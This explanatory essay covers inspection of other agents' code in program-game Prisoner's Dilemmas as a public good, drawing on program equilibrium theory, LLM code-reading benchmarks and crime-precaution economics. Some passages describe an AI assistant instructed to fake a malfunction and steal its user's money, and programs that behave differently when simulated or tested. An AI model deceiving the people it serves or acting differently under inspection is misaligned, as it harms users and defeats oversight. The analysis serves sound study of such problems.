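# Inspecting other players as a public good, and the free riders who leave it to others

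## Programs that read each other before they play

Before dealing with a partner, a software agent can sometimes read the partner's source code, run a copy to see what it does, or look up how the partner behaved in earlier deals. Inspection means using computing time, paying a fee or accepting a delay to learn how a partner will act, or has acted, before choosing one's own action. Throughout, k is the inspector's loss from doing this, measured in the same units as the agents' gains and losses from dealing.

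Suppose twenty trading agents share a marketplace and meet in pairs. In each deal, either side can deliver what it promised or keep the goods. Six agents read their partner's code before every deal and withhold delivery if that code would cheat them. The other fourteen read nothing and deliver to everybody. If the six turn away enough cheats, nobody gains by writing a cheating program, so the fourteen are as safe as the six without bearing k, the cost of reading. The owner of any one of the six could then switch off the reading and save k on every deal, losing nothing as long as the other five keep reading. But if all six owners do this, no agent will read the code of the next cheating program that arrives.

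Hardly anyone has directly studied free riding on other players' inspections. The relevant work is spread across the theory of games between computer programs, evolutionary models of punishment, a laboratory experiment, research on who verifies blockchain transactions, and the economics of shared and delegated checking. The basic model comes from the first of these.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Deals of this kind have the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each either cooperate (deliver) or defect (keep the goods). The payoffs used here come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The table lists what the player choosing the row receives.

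| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. These payoffs are equivalent to a game in which each cooperator gives up 1 so that the partner receives 3.

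An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, a defector always defects, and neither ever inspects other players. Writers on program games call the corresponding programs CooperateBot and DefectBot.

### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses an action for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz coined in 2004, if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

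The standard first example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee from the 1980s, before the term "program equilibrium" existed. The comparison isn't circular, because a program can contain a description of its own text through a well-known technique called quining.

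If two players, Ana and Ben, both submit CliqueBot, Ana's copy receives Ben's program as text, compares it with its own, finds no difference and cooperates. Ben's copy does the same, so each player gets 2.

If Ben submits any text other than CliqueBot's, it fails the comparison and Ana's copy defects, whatever Ben's program does. The best he can then get is 0, instead of the 2 he gets with CliqueBot. The same is true for Ana, so the pair is an equilibrium. In the ordinary game, Ben could defect and collect 3 because Ana's choice would stay the same, but here changing his program also changes her action.

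Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program can score above 0 against a partner that always defects. Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by playing independently, provided no player gets less than the worst the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that worst payoff is 0, so the possible payoffs range from those of mutual defection to those of mutual cooperation.

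### Comparing, proving and simulating

CliqueBot inspects by comparing two texts, which takes a single pass and very little computation. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it is bad at recognising programs that would cooperate with it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, is enough to make the original defect against the altered copy. One could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody must then work out beforehand, outside the program, which programs to trust.

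DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", uses a second method. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a length limit N, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues had published the idea earlier as FairBot, without the length limit in the main version. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the partner will too.

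Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to set off an endless chain. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this case to about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both copies would defect. The copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which holds that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". DupocBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its partner will, so the system can prove from the code alone that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Both copies find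 the proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation for FairBot. When proof length is limited, the argument needs a bounded version of the theorem and a large enough N.

The limit on proof length has to be large enough to be useful, which can make the search slow. Critch and colleagues consider a cousin of DupocBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. With a limit of ten characters it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. They think a limit of a billion characters, some 200,000 pages, would be ample. The simplest search tries every string in alphabetical order and takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They reply that a search that tries the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, and they conjectured in 2022 that good heuristics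 could make the method run on an ordinary retail computer. Duclaux and colleagues have since put such games into Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof). They determine what each program does by reasoning about it from outside, because running the searches would be impractical. Their formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months. Two of the pairings in their main table of eight programs still depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

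Proof search never accepts a defector, but it rejects any cooperator whose code is too complex to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues consider this a serious drawback when the partner is a large neural network, since proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

A third method is to run the partner's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another, without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the partner's response to it and copies that response. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. When two such programs meet, every level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the process stops. The average number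 of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 for ε = 0.05. Lowering ε increases the number of simulations, while raising it increases a defector's gain, because a defector collects 3 with probability ε. At ε = 0.05 a defector averages 0.15 per deal, far less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

Simulation works even on code that nobody can interpret, but it works less well in groups. Cooper and colleagues note that if each program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number grows exponentially when ε is small. They solve this by fixing the depth of the whole tree in advance, using random numbers passed down to the simulated programs. This also prevents a simulated program from telling that it is in a simulation. Hiding the simulation matters because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, if an inspector sees only how a program behaves on a set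 of test inputs, the program's owner can make it behave differently on every other input without the inspector noticing.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares text-matching, proof-based and simulating programs, which are all meant to achieve cooperation. Each cooperates with its own copy in equilibrium, but they differ in how much computation they need and the kinds of mistakes they make.

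### Language models as readers

The fourth method is to give a program's code to a language model and ask what the program will do. The model can read almost any program without needing a formal proof or running the code. It also makes mistakes, and the best measurement of how many is in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Their SPARC benchmark consists of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library. The model reads a strategy's source code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds of a game against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by playing the ten rounds.

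Names and comments can give a strategy away, so they tested three versions of the code. The first was the original. For the second they stripped out the comments and replaced the names of the strategies with meaningless ones. For the third they scrambled every name in the program, leaving only its logic. They also compared models that answered directly with models told to reason step by step first. A selection of the results:

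| Model | Original | Names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (built to reason before answering) | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (likewise) | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, direct answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

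Scrambling the names reduced accuracy only a little, which suggests that the models were following the logic of the code and not just recognising famous strategies. Programs that act partly at random were significantly harder to classify. The last two rows show that reasoning step by step nearly doubled Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, but this more accurate inspection takes more computation.

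These models date from between July 2024 and July 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Current systems are much better at code in general and would probably score higher, but it is unclear by how much.

Even with the best score, o4-mini is wrong about 29 of the 239 strategies. Some mistakes do more harm than others. An inspector that clears a defector gets −1 instead of 0. An inspector that mistakenly defects on a willing partner may lose more, because if the partner also reads code and foresees the defection, both get 0 instead of 2. An accuracy figure counts both mistakes the same. The task also differs a little from an inspector's, since the model predicts how a strategy treats someone who always cooperates, while an inspector needs to predict how the strategy will treat the inspector. And the people who wrote the library's strategies presumably weren't trying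 to fool a reader, as someone writing a cheating program would be.

In another experiment in the same paper, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played each other over ten rounds of rewriting. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and far less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules of reciprocity based on the opponent's earlier moves. Reading code did not reduce a program's payoff here, so saving k cannot explain the decline. The record of past behaviour had become a good enough substitute for reading the code.

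### Public goods and free riders

A public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from others and that one person's use does not reduce for anyone else. Defence against an invader is the usual example. In the marketplace of twenty agents, the absence of cheats would be another, since the six readers cannot keep it to themselves.

A free rider enjoys a public good and leaves others to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people have a reason to do this. What each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, members are likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. The result can be that some people contribute while others free ride, or that nobody contributes and the good isn't produced.

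According to the encyclopedia, not every such problem should be treated as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do. But someone who lives under a well-funded police force may prefer not to pay for it, yet might gladly join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. In that case, the incentive to contribute depends on how many others already contribute, and the same will turn out to be true of inspection.

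The fourteen agents who never read deliver the goods in every deal, so they cheat no partner. They are still second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the burden of policing defectors to others. This concept first became familiar from the study of punishment.

Modeling how such groups change over time requires a rule for which strategies spread. The most common is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the strategy's share, f its average payoff and F the population's average payoff, the share changes at the rate x(f − F). In a population split evenly between unconditional cooperators and defectors who meet at random, the cooperators earn 0.5 on average and the defectors 1.5, so the population average is 1. The cooperators' share therefore shrinks, with a rate of change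 of 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25. The model assumes only that successful strategies are copied or reproduce faster, so the players don't need to reason.

### Where reading is free

Standard program-game theory leaves out k. Duclaux and colleagues define a player's payoff in the usual way, as the payoff from the actions the two programs take. A program therefore earns the same whether or not it reads the other, as long as the actions are the same. Some work discounts payoffs by computing time, so that a sum won after a long calculation is worth less than the same sum won at once, but most of the theory does not.

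The omission matters little to whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it matters more once programs compete for shares of a population. Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics on their eight programs, among them CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. Every population they started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, because any two of these cooperate with each other and all three therefore earn exactly 2. DupocBot may be called a tolerant inspector, because it inspects other programs and cooperates with any that will cooperate with it, including those that never inspect.

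In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game, both players give DupocBot a probability of at least one ninth. But DupocBot and CooperateBot tie at 2 only because reading doesn't reduce DupocBot's payoff. If reading reduced that payoff by k per deal, DupocBot would earn 2 − k, while CooperateBot, which reads nothing, would still earn 2. This calculation uses the paper's payoffs but is not one of its results. Under the replicator dynamics, any such gap, however small, would shift shares from DupocBot to CooperateBot as long as there were no defectors.

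## Who benefits when one player inspects

An agent can gain by inspecting others once a population contains defectors. Suppose that a share d of a large population defects and that agents meet at random. An unconditional cooperator receives 2 from each cooperator it meets and loses 1 to each defector, so it averages 2(1 − d) − d. A tolerant inspector also receives 2 from each cooperator, but it foresees which partners will defect and defects on them too, so it gets 0 from them instead of −1. Inspecting reduces its payoff by k per deal, so it averages 2(1 − d) − k, which is d − k more than the unconditional cooperator. If one agent in ten defects, inspection prevents an average loss of 0.1 per deal, so the inspector is better off if reading a partner's code reduces its payoff by less than that.

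Other agents gain indirectly. A defector gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator and 0 from an inspector, so if one per cent of the population switches from cooperating unconditionally to inspecting, every defector's expected payoff falls by 0.03. The switch itself doesn't change the other cooperators' payoffs, because the switchers still cooperate with them and there are as many defectors as before. They gain only if the lower payoffs lead some defectors to stop defecting. Unconditional cooperators then gain more from the deterrence than the inspectors who produce it. For each one per cent of the population that turns from defecting to cooperating, an unconditional cooperator gains 0.03 per deal and an inspector 0.02, since the inspector was already avoiding the loss of 1.

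An owner deciding whether to switch on inspection has reason to compare only d with k. In a population of 10,000, switching on inspection for one agent lowers a defector's expected payoff by about 0.0003, which is too little to change what any defector does. These figures follow from the game's payoffs and are not published results.

The result changes if the defectors' payoffs also count. When an inspector turns a defector away, the inspector saves 1 and the defector loses 3, so their combined payoff falls by 2 before subtracting k. Inspection raises the total only if it turns enough defectors into cooperators.

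### Whether defectors can tell who inspects

Deterrence is a public good only if it also protects agents that do not inspect. It does so as long as defectors cannot tell inspectors from unconditional cooperators, because defectors then run the same risk with every partner. If defectors can tell them apart and can choose their partners, they will deal only with agents that do not inspect. The table compares the two cases in a large population where 10% of agents defect and each agent makes one deal per round.

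| | Defector | Unconditional cooperator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defectors cannot tell, 30% inspect** | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 − k |
| **Defectors cannot tell, 40% inspect** | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 − k |
| **Defectors can tell, 30% inspect** | 3 | 1.5 | 2 − k |
| **Defectors can tell, 40% inspect** | 3 | 1.4 | 2 − k |

In the upper half of the table, the additional inspectors lower the return to defecting from just above that of unconditional cooperation to just below it. With these payoffs, the two returns are equal when a third of the population inspects, whatever the share of defectors. With six readers in the marketplace of twenty, a newcomer who cheats everyone still averages 2.1, against 2 for one who delivers. A seventh reader lowers the cheat's average to 1.95.

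In the lower half, the additional inspectors do not reduce the defectors' earnings. The same number of defectors now share fewer victims, so each unconditional cooperator meets them more often and loses another 0.1. This displacement would stop only when defectors began to run out of agents that do not inspect.

Being visible also changes what an inspector gets in return for k. Inspecting is worth 0.1 per deal when defectors cannot tell who inspects and 0.5 when they can. With visible inspection, the value rises to 0.6 once 40% of the population inspects, because each new inspector makes it more dangerous not to inspect. Nobody can free ride on visible inspection, since the agents that leave it to others are the ones that get cheated.

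### Window bars and safes

Economists worked out this distinction for burglary. In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, Shavell (1991) modelled many identical households, many identical thieves and no police. Thieves can see bars on a window from the street, but they discover a safe only after breaking in. He separates three effects of such precautions. Theft reduction means a thief who breaks in takes less. Diversion means thieves choose another house. Deterrence means thieves steal less overall, because stealing pays less everywhere. The table shows which effects matter to whom.

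| | Theft reduction | Diversion | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One household buying a safe** | yes | no | no |
| **One household buying window bars** | yes | yes | no |
| **All households deciding together** | yes | no | yes |
| **Society, including thieves** | no | no | yes |

A household acting alone ignores the deterrent effect of its own safe, because thieves respond to what they find in houses generally and one more safe hardly changes that. When households act together, none can count on its bars to divert thieves to the neighbors, because the neighbors have bars too.

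The last row is less obvious. Shavell treats stolen goods as a transfer, so society loses only the thieves' effort and the money that households spend on protection. Thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft is worth as much as the goods. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $1,000 theft by 10% therefore saves about $100 worth of thieves' effort, the same amount that the victim saves through deterrence. A precaution that only reduces how much a thief takes after breaking in saves society nothing.

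Households therefore buy fewer safes than they would choose as a group, because each ignores deterrence. They may buy either too few bars or too many. They may buy too many if each householder is nearly certain that bars will send thieves next door, even though bars on every house would only halve the number of thefts.

The inspector's gain of d in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to theft reduction, because the inspector meets as many defectors as before but loses less to each. The increase from 0.1 to 0.5 when inspection is visible comes from diversion. The theft model and the game also lead to the same conclusion about the total, although in the game refusing a defector lowers the total by destroying a surplus of 2.

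Shavell assumes that thieves judge visible precautions with some error. Without error, thieves would never enter a house with slightly better protection than its neighbours, and each household would have a reason to outdo the rest. The only possible equilibrium would have so much protection that nobody steals. Even that might not be an equilibrium, because a household might prefer to spend nothing and risk theft. Source code that anyone can read exactly is closer to this error-free case than window bars are.

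### Hidden transmitters in cars

The best-known study to measure the benefit of a hidden precaution looked at LoJack, a small radio transmitter concealed in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Thieves cannot tell from the outside whether a car has one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reasoned that buying LoJack therefore does not make one's own car a less likely target, so any resulting fall in car theft across a city is a benefit to others.

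LoJack came to Massachusetts in 1986 and to eleven more markets by the end of 1994, so researchers could see how car theft changed as it arrived. According to *Lojack*, a set of university teaching slides about Ayres and Levitt's study, the data cover 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. They include local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, all of which could affect theft. According to the slides, this period was difficult to study because crime was changing rapidly. As a check, Ayres and Levitt looked at other crimes and found no appreciable change. This makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation and suggests that car thieves had not just turned to other crimes.

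*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. Other causes may have contributed to those declines. The estimated effect of LoJack itself is one fewer theft per year for every three transmitters in central cities.

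Owners who bought LoJack did benefit from it. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, against roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But insurers bear most of the cost of a theft, so an insured owner gained little. Ayres and Levitt estimate that owners and their insurers together received less than 10% of the total benefit. They also estimate that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was as much as 15 times its cost. Even a tenth of that would cover the price, which fits their finding that an uninsured owner in such an area could gain by buying one. Most other owners had much less reason to buy, and insurers' discounts were too small to make up the difference.

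Only about 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it entered a market. Such low coverage could still matter because of chop shops, which take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. According to the teaching slides, if 3% of cars have LoJack, a shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with the device, and one is enough to lead the police to the shop. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack helped break up 53 chop shops.

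An inspector in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have an effect like LoJack's. A defector it turns away loses one deal, so if 3% of potential victims start inspecting, the payoff from defecting falls by only 3%. To have such an effect, the inspector would have to warn other agents about the defectors it found, which would again benefit everyone else while lowering its own payoff. Cook and MacDonald, who study the economics of crime, argue that citizens cooperate too little with the police for much the same reason, since cooperating burdens them and usually brings them no reward.

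Ayres (2007) later doubted one premise of the study. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, he guessed, without testing it, that cars with LoJack probably are stolen less often, because an owner who wants to fake a theft for the insurance money would not keep a transmitter in the car. If he is right, LoJack is worth more to insurers than its effect on real thieves suggests, and he thought they should offer larger discounts. But about 2% of cars carried the device, so less fraud by their owners could explain only a small part of the falls in theft.

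### The same transmitter when thieves know where it is

In 2001, Ford began fitting LoJack to new cars of certain models in some Mexican states, free of charge. The cars carried no sticker, but dealers advertised which models had LoJack, so a thief could tell from a car's model and age whether it was likely to have a transmitter. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the program's effect using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, because states without the program would have been a misleading comparison if thieves had moved there.

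Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, from 247 to 128 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the program rose by 52%, or 22 cars a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to those states. The increase was largest in the nearest states. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models and suggests that thieves were supplying a market for parts, in which one model cannot easily replace another.

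The 18% figure is less certain than it looks because it counts only thefts of the same models. For other models in the states without LoJack, he estimates 42 additional thefts a year, with a standard error of 49. That estimate is consistent with no displacement to these cars, but also with enough to offset every theft prevented elsewhere. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), an earlier version of the study, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. There is good evidence that publicity pushed some thefts onto other people's cars, but only weak evidence of how many.

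Some car owners in the Mexican program came very close to free riding on inspection. After the first year, owners had to pay around $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did so. Thieves could tell the Ford models from other cars but could not tell which owners had paid, so the protection was a public good among owners of those models but did not extend to other cars. Thefts of these Fords were 51% below the expected level in their first year on the road and 44% below it in their second, so the 40% who had stopped paying still enjoyed most of the protection. Gonzalez-Navarro adds that thieves may not have known that the service was optional after a year.

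### Code that both sides can read

Standard program games have what Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency, so a cheat can read an inspector's code just as the inspector can read the cheat's. A program can therefore cooperate with tolerant inspectors and defect only against partners that read nothing. This earns it at least 2 per deal before its own reading costs, however many tolerant inspectors there are. Full transparency thus makes inspection resemble window bars, which protect only the house that has them, even when agents meet at random and cannot choose their partners.

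Inspecting at random does not change this. Suppose a program reads its partner's code in a share q of its deals and cooperates blindly in the rest. A cheat that sees q in the code expects 3(1 − q) from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it defects only if q is below one third. A program with a higher q protects itself, but cheats will still defect against programs whose q is below one third. The random draw hides which deals a program will inspect, but its inspections protect other programs only if cheats cannot tell which programs inspect.

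Hiding the inspectors' code would achieve that, but two DupocBots would then defect on each other and get 0 instead of 2, because DupocBot cannot prove anything about code it cannot read.

Some arrangements fall between these extremes. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to partial transparency, where a program receives some information about its partner but not necessarily enough to identify the partner's code. For example, it might only be able to send its partner queries, or it might know only which family of models the partner comes from. The two players may also receive different information. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. For deterrence to be public, though, the information would have to show whether an agent will cooperate without showing whether it inspects.

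An unconditional cooperator and a tolerant inspector that have met only cooperators have identical records of past deals, so a cheat that consults those records cannot tell them apart. The records differ once each has met a defector, because the inspector will have defected and the unconditional cooperator will have cooperated. Inspectors that rely on records are therefore hardest to tell apart from unconditional cooperators when defectors are rare.

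Inspectors may not want to blend in. Shavell notes that a car owner with a hidden alarm has a reason to put a sticker on the window, since it sends thieves to other cars. LoJack's makers avoided stickers because a thief who knew about the transmitter might try to prevent the car's recovery. An inspector that reads code risks less by being known. In the example above, becoming visible raises the value of inspecting from 0.1 to 0.5 per deal and leaves the unconditional cooperators worse off.

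Shavell adds that the sticker works only if owners without alarms cannot get one. Otherwise they will use it too, and thieves will soon learn nothing from it. The same applies to agents that announce that they inspect. If any agent can say so without inspecting, cheats will learn to ignore the claim, and the agents that don't inspect will again share in the protection. But a cheat that can read an agent's code can check whether the claim is true.

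### Public, private and mixed cases

Inspection is a public good to the extent that enough agents inspect to make defecting unattractive, defectors respond by defecting less, and defectors can't single out the agents that don't inspect. If defectors never change their behaviour, inspectors protect only themselves. If defectors can single out the agents that don't inspect, inspection is a private good that also harms those agents.

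*“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that people who would suffer most from a crime tend to take the most precautions, so a precaution that moves the crime to someone else may reduce the total harm. Displacement does not reduce harm in the basic game, because every victim of a defector loses exactly 1. But if one trading agent stood to lose 10 and another 1, a cheat that could not be deterred would do less harm by choosing the second.

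Most cases are probably mixed. Defectors may be able to recognise a group in which many agents inspect, as Mexican thieves could recognise certain Fords, without knowing which members inspect. Every member is then safer, including those who have never inspected, while agents outside the group may face more defectors than before.

Providing deterrence does not always require a sacrifice, even when the deterrence is fully public. As long as d is greater than k, an agent gains more from inspecting than it gives up, so one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for free riding is not met. Agents have reason to inspect for their own protection, and everyone else gets the deterrence free. If d falls below k, each inspector would do better to stop, even if the others still depend on its inspections to keep defectors away.

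## How the return to inspecting falls as defectors become rare

Inspecting is worth k only to someone who meets defectors often enough, but inspection itself discourages defecting. The simplest example of this conflict is a deal between one buyer who can inspect and one seller who cannot.

### One buyer and one seller

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before acting. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble gains more from theft than from honest work whenever Alice trusts it, so in every equilibrium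 of this game Bobble defects with high probability and Alice declines the offer.

Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see how it behaves. She hands over her money only if it cooperates there. The assistant either doesn't know whether it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first and Bobble's second.

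| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated Bobble, it would always cooperate, and she could then save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would steal the money. So in the equilibrium where they do business, both act partly at random.

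Alice simulates Bobble's assistant with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets $25,000 if the assistant cooperates, whether or not Alice simulates. If the assistant defects, Bobble gets $150,000 only when Alice trusts blindly, which also averages $25,000, so Bobble is indifferent between the two. The assistant defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts blindly, she gains $25,000 93% of the time and loses $100,000 the other 7%, an average gain of $16,250. If she simulates, she gains $25,000 93% of the time and always pays $7,000, which also averages $16,250. Both do better than they would without a deal, and a theft succeeds only about 1.2% of the time.

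The same numbers also describe a large market in which five buyers in six simulate and 7% of sellers have installed a thieving assistant. This reading doesn't require Bobble to choose exactly 7%, which may seem odd when it gains nothing by doing so. If there were more thieves, more buyers would simulate, and if there were fewer, more buyers would skip the simulation and save the $7,000.

### What an inspection is worth

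Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulating as Alice's average payoff if she could see Bobble's action for free before choosing, minus the best average payoff she can get without seeing it. When Bobble defects 7% of the time, she can do no better without seeing its action than to trust it. Seeing the action would save her $100,000 in 7% of cases, so simulating is worth $7,000, exactly what the programmer charges.

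Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a player simulates some of the time but not always, the value of simulating must equal its cost. The player would always simulate if it were worth more than its cost, and never if it were worth less. An equilibrium with occasional inspection therefore needs enough defection to make inspecting just worth its cost. If inspectors drove defection to zero, they would no longer have a reason to inspect.

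More defection makes inspection more valuable only up to a point. In this example, the value of simulating peaks at $20,000, when Bobble defects 20% of the time, so Alice would never pay more than that to simulate. Once Bobble defects more often than that, she would rather walk out than trust it blindly, so her savings would be safe even without simulating. Simulating then only helps her find an honest assistant she would otherwise have turned down, which becomes less likely as defection increases. Its value falls to zero when Bobble always defects.

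This also explains why the game has another equilibrium, in which nobody trades. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the chance of finding an honest assistant is too small to justify spending $7,000 on a simulation, so Alice walks out and both get $0. Bobble would get $0 whatever it told the assistant to do, so it has no reason to change its instructions. Making simulation cheaper doesn't remove this equilibrium, because simulating an assistant that is certain to defect has no value. To remove it, someone would have to pay Alice to simulate. She would then simulate every time, and Bobble would do best by cooperating.

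### Cheaper inspection and the rate of inspection

In the trading equilibrium, Alice does not simulate more often when simulation costs less. The row for $7,000 comes from the paper, and the other two rows follow from the same calculation.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$14,000** | 14% | 5/6 of the time | $7,500 | $25,000 |
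| **$7,000** | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| **$1,000** | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |

Alice has to simulate often enough that stealing earns Bobble no more than honest work. The required rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the programmer's fee. If a successful theft brought Bobble $300,000 instead of $150,000, Alice would have to simulate 11 times out of 12. The fee is part of Alice's payoffs, which determine how often Bobble defects, so a lower fee reduces defection and leaves the rate of inspection unchanged. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for two-player games. As the cost of simulation changes, the simulating player's strategy stays the same and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes form, such as $20,000 in Alice's case.

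Easy inspection can leave the players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two people could start a successful business, but one of them could later steal the profits by guessing the other's password. If that person could easily simulate the other's choice of password, the business would never start. However, Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where the only obstacle is that one player cannot trust the other, simulation that is easy enough makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both. They assume that simulation is always accurate and that the simulated program is the one that will act. In practice, Bobble might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

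### Inspectors, unconditional cooperators and defectors

Alice is the only buyer Bobble faces, so she cannot leave the simulating to somebody else. In a population, an agent can. Suppose that agents meet at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, and that defectors cannot tell who inspects. Let i be the share of tolerant inspectors, u the share of unconditional cooperators and d the share of defectors, so that i + u + d = 1. The average payoffs per deal are:

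| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **Tolerant inspector** | 2(i + u) − k |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2(i + u) − d |
| **Defector** | 3u |

No published study seems to analyse exactly this population, so the results below are derived here from these payoffs and the replicator dynamics.

As before, inspecting beats unconditional cooperation only when d is greater than k, and defecting beats unconditional cooperation only when fewer than a third of the population inspects. So if k is below 2/3, there is one mixture in which all three strategies earn the same and their shares stay constant: i = 1/3, u = 2/3 − k and d = k. When k is 0.1, a third of the agents inspect, about 57% cooperate unconditionally and 10% defect, and every agent averages 1.7 per deal.

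As with Alice and Bobble, the cost of inspection determines how many agents defect, while the share that inspects depends only on how tempting it is to defect. Halving the inspection cost k from 0.1 to 0.05 would replace half the defectors with unconditional cooperators, and a third of the population would still inspect.

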